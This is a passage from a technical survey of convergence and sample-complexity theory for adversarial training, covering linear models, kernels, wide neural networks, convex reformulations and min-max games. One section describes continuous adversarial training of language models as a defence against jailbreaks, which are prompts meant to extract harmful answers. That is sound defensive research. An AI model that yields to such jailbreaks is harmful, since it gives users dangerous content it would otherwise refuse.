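This is extremely slow. With steps of size 1 on the summed loss, the ratio is still 0.33 after a thousand steps and takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps to reach 0.1. The robust margin is much less sensitive to the direction of θ, because it equals 0.25 times the cosine of the angle between θ and (1, 0). After a thousand steps it is already 0.238, out of a maximum of 0.25. A convergence rate for the direction can therefore make training look much worse than it is.

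### Why no single rate covers every data set

Feng and Paudice prove that the loss falls at a rate of about 1/t on each robustly separable data set, but the rate is not uniform over all such data sets. For any radius r below 2 and any T above 64/r, they construct a data set on which the loss is still high after T steps, whatever the constant step size.

The data set has one example,

x = (2, 1/q, …, 1/q) with q = 4T²,

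where the entry 1/q appears q² times. The attacker can reverse the sign of every small entry, so the best weights are zero on all of them, and the robust margin of the direction (1, 0, …, 0) is a comfortable 2 − r.

If T = 100 and r = 1, then q is 40,000 and there are 1.6 billion small entries. The weights start at zero, where the attack has no effect on the loss. The first step, of size η, sets the first weight to η and each of the others to η/80,000. The others are tiny, but their absolute values add up to 20,000η, so the attack now lowers the score by about that much. The clean score is only 2.5η. The next step pushes each small weight far below zero, because the slope of |θⱼ| is as large near zero as it is far away. The small weights then keep jumping across zero, and during the first T steps they reduce the score by far more than the first weight can add.

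The two results are compatible because the constant in the 1/t rate depends on the data set. The curves min(1, T/t), one for each T, behave similarly. Each eventually falls as 1/t, but the curve for T is still at 1 when t = T, so no single bound that tends to zero covers them all. In Feng and Paudice's proof of the 1/t rate, the hidden constants contain ‖x‖ + r√d. This is about 4rT² for the bad data set, so the rate only becomes useful long after step T.

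The ℓ2 bound of Charles and colleagues has no such hidden dependence on the dimension. For a given γ − r, the same bound holds for every data set whose inputs have length at most 1. The small weights are a problem under ℓ∞ attacks because the ℓ1 norm is not differentiable wherever a single weight is zero.

Feng and Paudice recount that ordinary logistic regression with a constant step size of order T reaches a loss of order 1/T² after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, though the loss may go up and down at first. In adversarial training on the bad data set, however, the loss rises infinitely often, so it never settles into a steady decrease.

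However, the bad data set has dimension about 16T⁴, and T must be at least 33, so its inputs have at least about 19 million coordinates. The theorem rules out a dimension-independent rate, but it does not show that training is slow on inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Moving the kinks into a constraint

The slow convergence is a property of the algorithm, not of the problem. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, replace the norm in the loss with a new variable z and solve

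minimise (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ + z)) subject to z ≥ r‖θ‖₁.

The loss increases with z, so at the best solution z equals r‖θ‖₁ and the two problems agree. The new loss is smooth in θ and z, and the kinks are only in the constraint. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects back onto the permitted set. For ℓ∞ attacks, the projection reduces the size of every weight by the same amount and sets any weight smaller than that amount to zero. Without this step, the small weights would jump around zero.

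On Feng and Paudice's data set for T = 100 and r = 1, the standard bound for projected gradient descent guarantees a worst-case loss below 0.19 after 100 steps. The bound does not depend on the dimension, because the smoothness constant depends only on the length of x, which is √5.

For each ℓ∞ solver that Ribeiro and colleagues compare, the table gives the work per step and the guaranteed error after k steps, omitting constants. The rates assume that the loss has a finite minimiser. On separable data, these rates hold up to logarithmic factors.

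| Method | Work per step | Error after k steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on single-step attacks | nd | 1/√k |
| Projected gradient descent | nd + d log d | 1/k |
| Projected gradient descent with momentum | nd + d log d | 1/k² |
| SAGA (one example per step) | d log d | n/k |

SAGA stores the latest gradient of each example and uses these gradients to make its steps less noisy. The additional d log d term comes from sorting the weights for the projection and is small when n is large. On MNIST with r = 0.01, the projected methods came closer to the minimum than training on single-step attacks did in the same number of iterations.

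### Regression and the ridge penalty

In regression the label y is a number, and the loss is the squared error. An attacker can shift the prediction ⟨θ, x⟩ by up to r‖θ‖_q in either direction and will shift it away from y. The worst-case loss of one example is therefore

(|y − ⟨θ, x⟩| + r‖θ‖_q)².

This resembles ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the squared error, but here the norm is inside the square.

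Sabelli makes the connection exact for stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks, when each step uses a fresh Gaussian example. In high dimension d, the adversarial risk (the expected worst-case loss on new data) stays close during training to the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations, in which one unit of time stands for d training steps. Over any fixed period, the difference is at most of order d^(−a) for any a below ½, with probability close to one. The equations track how large the weights are, and how well they match the true weights, along each principal direction of the data. They also cover mixtures of two Gaussian classes and logistic regression.

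For least squares with one class, the formula for the adversarial risk shows where the ridge penalty comes from. Let v² be the mean squared error on clean data. The error is Gaussian, so its average absolute value is v√(2/π), and half the mean of the worst-case loss is

½v² + √(2/π)·r·v‖θ‖ + ½r²‖θ‖².

Differentiating in θ gives a multiple of the gradient for ridge regression. With q = ‖θ‖/v, the strength of the ridge penalty is

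λ = (r² + √(2/π)·r/q)/(1 + √(2/π)·r·q),

and the learning rate is multiplied by the denominator. Both change as training proceeds. For r = 0.5, λ is about 4.1 when q = 0.1, 0.46 when q = 1, and 0.06 when q = 10. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weights strongly while the fit is poor and only weakly once the fit is good. The noise in the updates differs slightly from that of stochastic gradient descent on the matching ridge problem, but Sabelli shows that the difference between the two risk curves is at most of order r² over any fixed period in which the risks and weight norms stay bounded above and away from zero.

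If q settles to a limit, so does λ, and the weights approach a ridge solution. This solution multiplies the component of the true weights along a direction with data variance s by s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.46, a direction of variance 1 keeps 68% of its weight, and one of variance 0.01 keeps 2%. The limiting λ depends on the learning rate, so a run with a constant rate can settle on weights that differ slightly from those that minimise the adversarial risk.

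The same equations show how the error that the attacker leaves on every example rules out steady progress towards that minimiser at any constant learning rate η. In each step, the expected squared distance to it changes by

−2η·(progress) + η²·(noise).

The distance shrinks only if η is below twice the ratio of progress to noise. In ordinary regression without label noise, both terms vanish together, so the limit on η can stay constant (it is 2 in Sabelli's scaling if all variances are 1). With attacks, only the progress term vanishes at the minimiser, so the limit falls to zero. The best η at each moment is half the limit, but computing it requires knowing the minimiser, so it is useful as a benchmark but not as a practical schedule.

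### Solvers built on ridge regression

When the training set is fixed, the problem is convex, and one can aim for the exact minimiser. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, a 2022 paper that links the method to parameter shrinkage, noted that optimisation was still inefficient and called for tailored solvers. The solver that Ribeiro and colleagues propose for regression uses the identity

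(a + b)² = min over 0 < s < 1 of [ a²/s + b²/(1 − s) ],

whose minimum is at s = a/(a + b). For a = 3 and b = 1, for example, s = ¾ gives 12 + 4 = 16. Set a to the absolute error on one example and b to r‖θ‖₂. For fixed values of s, one for each example, the whole training loss is a weighted squared error plus a ridge penalty. The solver repeats two steps:

1. Solve the weighted ridge regression for θ.
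2. Recompute every s from the new errors and the new norm.

Neither step can raise the loss. A tiny constant keeps the weights finite when an error or a coefficient is zero, and the method then converges to the solution of a problem nearly identical to the original. For ℓ∞ attacks, the same identity has one share for each coefficient, so each θⱼ gets its own penalty.

Solving the ridge problem exactly takes on the order of d²n + d³ operations, or n²d + n³ if there are more coefficients than examples. An approximate solution is enough, since the next round changes the problem anyway. The conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve linear equations, finds one using on the order of nd operations per iteration.

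Ribeiro and colleagues tested the solver on predicting traits of 504 wheat lines from whole-genome data. It converged in less than five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose tool for convex problems, had not converged after a day. The resulting model explained 35% of the variance in the trait using a default radius, with no tuning. The lasso, a standard sparse regression method, explained 38% with a penalty tuned by cross-validation. On a separate data set about abalone, an attack of radius 0.2 reduced the share of variance explained (R²) to 0.18 for the adversarial model and to −0.37 for the lasso, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

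### Kernel regression

Kernel methods extend linear regression to nonlinear functions by applying a linear model to features φ(x), of which there may be infinitely many. The attack on the input no longer has a formula, because φ bends the ball of permitted inputs into a complicated shape. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker add any vector of length at most r to the features instead. The worst-case loss is then

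(|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm that belongs to the kernel. The ridge-based solver still applies, with a kernel ridge regression in each round. This takes order n³ operations, and a few rounds are usually enough.

A feature attack of radius r is at least as strong as any input attack that moves φ(x) by at most r, so low training loss under feature attacks also guarantees low loss under those input attacks. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−g‖x − x′‖²), the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) is 2 − 2exp(−g‖x − x′‖²), so the guarantee covers

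‖x − x′‖ ≤ √((1/g)·log(2/(2 − r²))).

The paper's table has r here instead of r². When r is below 1, this error makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. With g = 1 and r = 0.1, the correct limit is 0.07, but the table's formula gives 0.23.

In experiments on the abalone data, Ribeiro and colleagues attacked the inputs at test time with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Training with a feature radius of 0.1 gave an R² of 0.30 under attack and 0.38 on clean data. A feature radius of 0.01 gave 0.18 under attack and 0.56 on clean data. Kernel models trained on ℓ∞ input attacks reached 0.57 on clean data but −0.11 under attack, hardly better than the −0.16 of kernel ridge regression without adversarial training. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that feature attacks make optimisation easier. They may be right, but the input-attack baseline also seems weak, since it barely beat kernel ridge regression under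 attack. It was trained for 300 epochs, at a radius of 0.05 according to the text and 0.1 according to the table.

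## Proofs for neural networks

The convergence proofs for linear classifiers rely on a worst-case loss that is convex in the weights. Neural networks lack this property, but very wide ones come close to it. When a network has enough units, tiny changes in all the weights add up to a large change in the output, so training does not have to move any weight far. Over such short distances the output is almost linear in the weights, although it remains a complicated function of the input. Theorists call this the lazy regime, or the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime after the kernel that describes the linearised network.

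### Training close to the initial weights

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study a network with H trainable layers of m ReLU units each. The initial weights are random, and after every gradient step the algorithm projects each layer back to within a distance R/√m of its starting point. Constants aside, the theorem requires

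m ≥ R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷ and m ≥ d².

After about R²H²/ε² steps, with high probability, at least one iterate's loss under the attack used in training is at most ε above the lowest worst-case loss Φ in the permitted region.

For H = 2, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives only 400 steps but a width of about 7 × 10¹¹. Each layer would have more than 10²³ weights, and training could change the layer by only about a trillionth of its initial length. The output could still change by about 1, because the vector of fixed output weights has length about √m.

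The proof extends an argument from online learning. When a loss is convex, a short gradient step brings the weights closer to any weights w with a lower loss, even if the step raises Φ. Here the loss is only nearly convex in the weights, so the argument works as long as the loss under the current attack exceeds Φ(w) by more than a small approximation error. Since the weights start near w, the loss can't stay that high for long.

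The theorem doesn't require a strong attack, and the attack's output may change discontinuously as the weights change, but the guarantee covers only the attack used in training. If that attack returned every image unchanged, the theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee only a low clean loss.

The theorem also leaves open whether the region contains any robust network. Gao and colleagues address this for two-layer networks with smooth activations, where training needs no projection and a width of order R⁴/ε² is enough. They assume that some function in the NTK's function space fits every permitted perturbation of every training input, and show that a wide enough network near the initial weights can approximate it. But R may have to be enormous. For the squared ReLU activation, their explicit width bound is 1/ε raised to a power proportional to d. If that power were d itself, the bound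 for a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.1 would be 10³⁰⁷² units.

Robust fitting requires larger models in at least one sense. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Gao and colleagues prove that if a class can fit any labels on any n well-separated points in d dimensions, and keep each label constant in a ball around its point, its VC dimension is at least of order nd. If the class only has to fit the points themselves, order n log n is enough. For the CIFAR-10 training set, nd is about 150 million. Networks for real images may need a smaller VC dimension, because they do not have to fit arbitrary labels.

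### A polynomial width for separated data

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove the exponential dependence on d for two-layer ReLU networks. They scale all inputs to length 1 and assume that any two training inputs are at least a distance s apart, with s greater than 2r. The width in their theorem is polynomial in d and in (n/ε)^(1/γ), where

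γ = s(s − 2r).

This quantity comes from comparing inner products. An attacked copy of xᵢ has an inner product of at least 1 − r²/2 with xᵢ itself, and of at most 1 − (s − r)²/2 with any other training input. The gap between these two numbers is exactly γ/2. A robust function can therefore take the form

Σᵢ yᵢ q(⟨xᵢ, x⟩),

where q is a polynomial that is close to 1 above the gap and close to 0 below it. A narrower gap requires a steeper polynomial, with a degree of about 1/γ up to logarithmic factors. Imitating a polynomial of high degree takes a wide network.

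The attacker can choose any input in the ball, so the linear approximation has to hold at all inputs at once. Earlier proofs bounded the chance of failure at a single input so loosely that they needed exponential width to guarantee this. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues show that this chance is at most about exp(−m^(1/3)), which is small enough that the approximation is likely to hold at every point of a very fine grid of inputs when the width m is polynomial in d.

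Training takes on the order of R²/ε² steps without projection, where R is also polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ). As before, the guarantee is for the loss under the attack used in training, and it bounds Φ only if that attack is exact.

Whether the bound is practical depends heavily on how far apart the inputs are. In high dimension, random inputs of the kind the paper considers are about 1.22 apart, so at r = 0.05 the exponent 1/γ is about 0.7. If the two closest inputs were 0.3 apart, the exponent would be about 17, and with n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, (n/ε)^(1/γ) would be about 10⁹⁵. The separation condition applies even to images with the same label, so a single duplicate violates it. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues suggest leaving out the few images that are too close to others and accepting errors on them.

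### When lazy networks stay vulnerable

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They consider two-layer ReLU networks

h(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ ReLU(⟨wₛ, x⟩),

with independent random signs aₛ and standard Gaussian initial weights. Training may move each wₛ by at most C/√m, for some constant C. For inputs of length 1, they prove that a single gradient step of length of order 1/√d changes the predicted label. For any given input, this holds with high probability for all networks in the region at once, including those from adversarial training. On any distribution of inputs of length 1, the robust error of every such network is at least 0.9.

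Small perturbations can change the sign of the trained network's output because the random function it computes before training is steep. At a typical input of dimension d, that function has absolute value about 0.7 and a gradient of length about 0.7√d. For a 784-pixel MNIST image scaled to length 1, a step of about 0.04 is enough to change the sign. Training within the region can change the output by at most C and the gradient by much less than √d, so the function remains steep.

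The proof requires the width to be between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. If the constants are one, no width satisfies both conditions until d reaches about three million, so the experiments are important evidence for ordinary dimensions. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues trained networks to separate the digits 0 and 1 and projected the weights back into the region. With 1,000 units and C = 10, adversarially trained networks lost all their robust accuracy at perturbations slightly larger than 5/√d. In another test, with 784 pixels and perturbations of length 0.2, networks became completely robust against PGD once each weight vector could move a little more than 25/√m.

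Wang, Mianjy and colleagues suggest that the robust classifier that Gao and colleagues assume may not exist. They mention that the two papers initialise the output weights differently, but consider this potentially unimportant. In fact it matters a great deal. In the two-layer network of Gao and colleagues, every hidden unit has a twin with the same initial weights and the opposite output sign, so the initial function is exactly zero. Now move each unit by C/√m along a fixed unit vector u if its output sign is positive, and against u if it is negative. In a very wide network, the output becomes approximately

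(C/2)⟨u, x⟩,

which is a linear classifier. If the data have a margin larger than r in the direction u, this network withstands every attack of radius r while staying within the lazy region. The theorem of Wang, Mianjy and colleagues therefore depends on the random initial function.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues also make the initial function small, with output weights of size m^(−1/3) and hidden weights of variance 1/m. They let the weights move by up to R, which grows as ε falls, whereas C is constant. The theorems therefore don't contradict each other. Lazy networks are vulnerable with standard independent initialisation and a fixed C, but they can be robust if the initial function is small or the weights may move further.

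Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, use both of these freedoms to bound the loss on new data. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks on any data distribution, including ones with noisy labels. It assumes an exact attack and stops training early, before the weights have moved far. If the output is scaled down in proportion to ε, the expected worst-case logistic loss is within order ε of the best that any classifier could achieve. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes

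R²/ε² steps, R⁸/ε⁸ hidden units and max(1, rm)·R²/ε² training examples,

where R measures the complexity of a nearly optimal classifier. With R = 1, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.1, these come to 100 steps, 100 million units and a billion examples. R is usually unknown and may be far larger than 1. The number of examples grows with the width because the bound has to allow for the ways in which perturbations can affect each hidden unit.

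A nearly optimal loss does not guarantee a nearly optimal error rate. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, the labels are random, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. Always predicting the same label gives an error of 1/2. A classifier that outputs 0.001 at one input and −0.001 at the other has almost the same loss, but the attacker can make it wrong every time. Li and Telgarsky prove that moving the decision threshold away from zero solves this problem. With the logistic loss, the best threshold gives a robust error at most 1.23√g above the optimum, where g is the excess worst-case loss.

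### Networks of any width on separable data

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, avoid conditions on width by assuming that some linear classifier separates the data with margin γ. Inputs have length at most 1, and the attacker can move an input by up to r, where r < γ. The network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which output z for positive z and αz for negative z. Training updates the hidden weights on one fresh example at a time.

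The convergence proof extends the perceptron argument for linear classifiers. It uses a reference network in which every hidden unit points along the separating direction or against it, depending on the sign of its output weight. Every update on an attacked example moves the weights towards this reference, because the attack leaves a margin of γ − r and each unit has a slope of at least α. The length of the weights grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so the network can't keep making large errors.

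For any attack algorithm, this shows that some iterate has an error of at most 2ε on new data under that same attack, on average over training runs, within about

4(1 + r)²/((γ − r)²α²ε²)

updates, provided the initial weights are not large. With γ = 0.2, r = 0.1, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, that is about 770,000 updates for an error of at most 10%. If the attack is exact, this is a bound on the true robust error, at any width.

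Mianjy and Arora also try to replace the exact attack with PGD. The logistic loss is nearly flat at an image that the network classifies with high confidence, which slows the attack. They therefore let the attacker maximise −log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the score of the correct label. This reflected loss has the same maximiser as the logistic loss, but it is concave in z and has a slope of almost −1 when z is large. PGD still needs a number of steps proportional to the squared length of the weights.

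The resulting guarantee for PGD is limited because an example counts as an error only if some attack pushes the score of the correct label below −β. When the hidden weights have total length 1 and each output weight is ±1/√m, the theorem requires β to be at least 2(1 − α)r. An attack of radius r can change this score by at most r, so any example that counts must have a clean score below (2α − 1)r. For α up to 1/2, this bound is zero or negative, so the network already misclassifies the clean image and the theorem guarantees nothing beyond low clean error. A corollary allows β to be arbitrarily small, but it does so by shrinking the output weights, which shrinks all the scores too. The full robustness guarantee for PGD holds only at α = 1, where the network is linear.

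The reflected loss is useful for testing. On the digits 0 and 1, an ordinary network had an error of 0.3% under an ℓ2 PGD attack on the usual loss, and 25.6% under the same attack on the reflected loss. The fast gradient sign method gave identical results with both losses, because the sign of a gradient does not depend on its size. On CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255 and 16 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.9% for networks trained with the usual loss and 48.8% for those trained with the reflected loss.

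### Learning robust features

Training hardly changes the hidden units of a lazy network, so these proofs can't explain how adversarial training affects what the units detect. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies this with a data model called sparse coding. Each input is x = Mz + ξ, where M is a fixed rotation, ξ is noise, and z has d coordinates, of which only about k are nonzero, with k at most d^0.499. The nonzero coordinates have sizes between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, where all entries of w* are of similar size.

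A linear classifier can separate such data, but not robustly. For example, suppose d is a million, k is 100, there is no noise or rotation, and each entry of w* is 1 or −1. If the nonzero coordinates are all ±0.1, the linear score typically has size 1. An attack of length 0.005, spread evenly over all million coordinates, shifts the score by 5.

A network of ReLU units can withstand this attack if each unit responds to one coordinate, and only when that coordinate exceeds 0.01 in size. The attacker then cannot activate units that should be silent, and can shift the total score of the 100 active coordinates by at most 0.05. Before the attack, this network's possible scores are multiples of 0.18, so the attack cannot change the sign of any nonzero score.

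Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network finds classifiers that are nearly perfect on clean data, using polynomially many examples and steps. However, these classifiers have near-zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and much longer training. Each hidden unit learns a useful feature plus a small "dense mixture", a component that points slightly along all the features. In the example, a mixture with a tenth of the feature's length responds 100 times as strongly to the spread-out attack as the feature does. Clean images barely activate the mixture because they contain few features, so ordinary training does little to remove it.

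Adversarial training removes these mixtures and leaves the rest of each unit mostly unchanged. The proof covers training with a simple one-step attack, but the trained network has nearly perfect accuracy against every perturbation of the same radius. This guarantee is much stronger than those that cover only the training attack, but it depends on the sparse structure of the data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the hidden weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 also stayed highly correlated with their earlier values when adversarial training followed ordinary training. Adversarial training raised one such ResNet-34's robust accuracy from zero to more than 42%, but its clean accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%.

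Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network's NTK cannot achieve meaningful robust accuracy on this data with any training algorithm, because it cannot filter out weak signals. This does not contradict Li and Telgarsky's theorem, in which the complexity R, and with it the width, can grow as large as the data require.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) models images as containing robust features, which are sparse but hard to perturb, and non-robust features, which are dense but easy to perturb. The paper proves that a two-layer convolutional network with smoothed ReLU units mostly learns the non-robust features in ordinary training, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

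A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robust feature appears in one patch of an image with strength 1, and a non-robust feature appears in 50 patches with strength 0.1. A network that adds up the patches receives a total signal of 1 from the robust feature and 5 from the non-robust one, so gradient descent initially learns the non-robust feature five times as fast. An attacker who can lower each feature by 0.1 in every patch reduces these signals to 0.9 and 0, so only the robust feature still helps to predict the label. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two accounts better describes real images, and both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

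### A two-unit network with a slow margin

Since ordinary gradient descent tends to increase margins, one might hope that long training would make a network robust without any attacks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, show how slow this can be, even in a tiny example. The data are the points −1 and 1, labelled −1 and 1, and the network has two ReLU units:

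h(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The best decision boundary is x = 0, which gives a robust margin of 1. Gradient descent on the exponential loss converges to this boundary for almost all initial weights with a loss below 0.5 and any constant step size up to 0.5. But after t steps the margin is still short of 1 by an amount of order 1/ln t.

Once each unit responds to only one of the points, the boundary is at

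x = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

Every update changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, and changes w₂ and b₂ by equal amounts in opposite directions. As the two units' updates become equal in size, the numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights. The denominator grows only like ln t, because the loss and its gradient shrink as the weights grow.

For example, start from w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25 and zero biases. The boundary starts at 0, so the margin is initially perfect. With a small step size η, the update rules lower the margin to about 0.79 before it starts to recover. The margin reaches 0.92 when ηt is about a million, but doesn't reach 0.99 until ηt is about 10⁵⁶.

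Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive and argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since they can contain the same slow dynamics. The rate is certainly prohibitive for reaching the last percent of the margin, but 92% of the best margin would be enough for many purposes, and the example does not show what fraction a large network would reach. The theorem also covers only ordinary training. In linear models, adversarial training can make the margin grow considerably faster, and it might do the same here.

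### Convex reformulations

Adversarial training of some two-layer networks can be replaced with an equivalent convex problem. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) does this for polynomial activations and proves that the convex problem has the same optimal value as the original nonconvex one.

If the activation is a polynomial of degree two, the whole network computes a quadratic function of its input,

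p(x) = xᵀQx + ⟨q, x⟩ + q₀,

however many hidden units it has. One can therefore optimise over Q, q and q₀ and afterwards convert the solution back into hidden units. Penalties on the original weights become convex penalties on these coefficients.

The attacker's problem is then to minimise yp(x + δ) over a ball. This can be nonconvex, but for an ℓ2 ball a classical result known as the S-lemma makes it tractable. The score yp(x + δ) is at least s for every permitted δ exactly when some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

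yp(x + δ) − s ≥ λ(r² − ‖δ‖²) for all δ.

One direction holds because the right-hand side is nonnegative inside the ball, and the other follows from the S-lemma. The condition requires a certain quadratic to be nonnegative everywhere, which is a convex constraint on the unknowns. With one such constraint per training example, adversarial training becomes a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem. For an ℓ∞ ball, which needs a separate constraint for each coordinate, the same approach generally gives only a bound. This is consistent with the fact that maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard.

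The program's size limits its use. It has about d²/2 unknown coefficients and n constraints on matrices with d + 1 rows. For MNIST, that is about 300,000 coefficients and 60,000 constraints. A general-purpose solver that stores a full matrix with one row per coefficient would need about 750 gigabytes for that matrix alone. The paper therefore uses its exact solver, built on CVXPY, only for small problems.

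It also applies the convex approach to the last two layers of deep image classifiers, including a ResNet. This greatly improved robust accuracy and did better than sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Here the exact guarantee covers perturbations of the features entering these two layers, not of the image.

The paper also covers ReLU networks, where the combinatorics are harder. For fixed training data, each hidden unit is active on some inputs and inactive on others. If these patterns were known in advance, the output would be linear in the weights. For n inputs in d dimensions, the number of possible patterns is polynomial in n when d is fixed but grows exponentially with d. It can be about four trillion for 100 inputs in 10 dimensions. An attack can also change the pattern by moving an input across a unit's boundary. A convex program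 can require every unit to keep its pattern throughout each input's perturbation ball, but this may exclude the best robust network.

### Games between two networks

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, December 2025) proved global convergence for a class of games in which each player controls a two-layer network. The loss is strongly convex in the output of the minimiser's network and strongly concave in the output of the maximiser's, and the two outputs interact only through a bilinear term. The loss is neither convex nor concave in the weights.

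Alternating gradient descent-ascent, started from random weights, finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. The equilibrium is global, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by switching to any other weights. The number of steps grows as κ³ log(1/ε), times a polynomial in the other parameters. The width must be of order n³/d, up to logarithms, times the square of the strong-convexity constant. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n³/d is about 4 × 10¹⁰.

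The proof shows that the loss satisfies the two-sided PL condition along the algorithm's path. Suppose a change in a player's weights can move the network's output in any direction, and let σ be the smallest singular value of the output's derivative with respect to those weights. A gradient of size g in the output then becomes a gradient of size at least σg in the weights, so strong convexity with constant μ in the output gives a PL constant of about σ²μ. In a wide random network, σ starts well above zero. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis bound the total distance the weights move and show that σ stays large enough throughout.

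The theorem doesn't cover the standard form of adversarial training, although the paper lists adversarial training among its motivations. In an image attack, the perturbation passes through the classifier's own network, so the loss doesn't split into two separate outputs with a bilinear link.

In a second theorem, both networks are fixed and the players choose the inputs instead. If the weights are random, the same algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in order 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. This is one of the few proofs that a gradient method can succeed at an input attack on a nonlinear network. The proof relies on properties of random weights that training could remove, so the result does not carry over to trained classifiers.

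### Adversarial training of language models

For language models, adversarial training aims to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse to give. Searching over possible prompts takes a lot of computation because text is discrete. Continuous adversarial training instead runs PGD on the embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words inside the model. It is not obvious why training on these artificial vectors should protect against real prompts.

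Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analyse a simplified version of this problem. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, a transformer layer without the usual softmax function, preceded by a trainable embedding matrix W. Each prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression task and a new input whose label the model must predict. During training, the attacker moves the embedding of each solved example by up to a fixed radius. At test time, the attacker changes the last few solved examples themselves.

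The model's error under the test-time attack has a proven upper bound that falls as the training radius grows. The geometry makes this plausible. If σ is the largest singular value of W, changing an input by a distance c moves its embedding by at most σc. Training with embedding radius R therefore covers all input changes up to R/σ. With R = 1, this is 0.5 for σ = 2 but only 0.1 for σ = 10. Very small singular values, however, nearly erase information that the model needs for its prediction. The bound is likewise lower when the singular values are neither too large nor too small.

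This led Fu and Wang to add a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values to continuous adversarial training. In tests on six language models against six common jailbreak attacks, the penalty gave a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than the original method. These tests support the penalty as a practical technique, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind it, since a penalty on the embeddings could help for other reasons.

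The theorem concerns regression with linear attention, where a small change to an input is a meaningful attack, but a language model has many nonlinear layers, and a jailbreak often adds a suffix of new words. Continuous adversarial training, as Fu and Wang define it, perturbs only the embeddings of words already in the prompt, so the covering argument does not extend to added words. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, so the true error may not fall when the bound does.

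## How much data and computation robust learning needs together

A classifier can withstand every attack on its training examples and still be useless on new ones. Suppose it gives every input within distance r of a training example that example's label, and answers +1 everywhere else. If no input is within r of two training examples with different labels, its robust training error is zero, but it answers +1 on every new input farther than r from the training examples, whatever the correct label. Trained networks can have a milder form of this problem. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 that fitted its training images even under attack. It correctly classified 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean ones.

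Robust error on new data is the robust training error plus the generalisation gap. Convergence theorems concern only the training error. The gap depends on the number of examples, and limits on computation restrict which classifiers a learner can find from them.

The simplest bound on the gap counts classifiers. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, consider a finite list of N candidates, the best of which has robust error p. If a learner picks the candidate with the lowest robust training error, then about

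4 · ln N · (p + a)/a²

examples are enough for a robust error of roughly p + a. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^(32,000,000) settings. For p = 0 and a = 0.1, the formula gives about 900 million examples. But the same count applies when there is no attacker, so it does not show whether robustness takes more data. That requires a lower bound for robust learning that exceeds an upper bound for ordinary learning.

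### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues prove both bounds for a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ* + σg, where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d and g is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level σ is of order d^(1/4), so when the dimension d is large, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, whose size per coordinate is about 1.

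One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner can use the weights w = yx, which equal θ* plus noise. Leaving out two smaller noise terms, the score on a new example with noise g′ is

d + σ²⟨g, g′⟩.

The second term has a typical size of σ²√d. If σ = ½d^(1/4), this is d/4, so a wrong prediction requires a deviation four times the typical size, which happens about 0.003% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by r‖w‖₁. The coordinates of w are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 0.8σ, so the attack removes about 0.8σrd. Averaging yx over n examples keeps the signal and divides the noise by √n. The score then stays positive under attack if

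n > 0.64σ²r² = 0.16r²√d.

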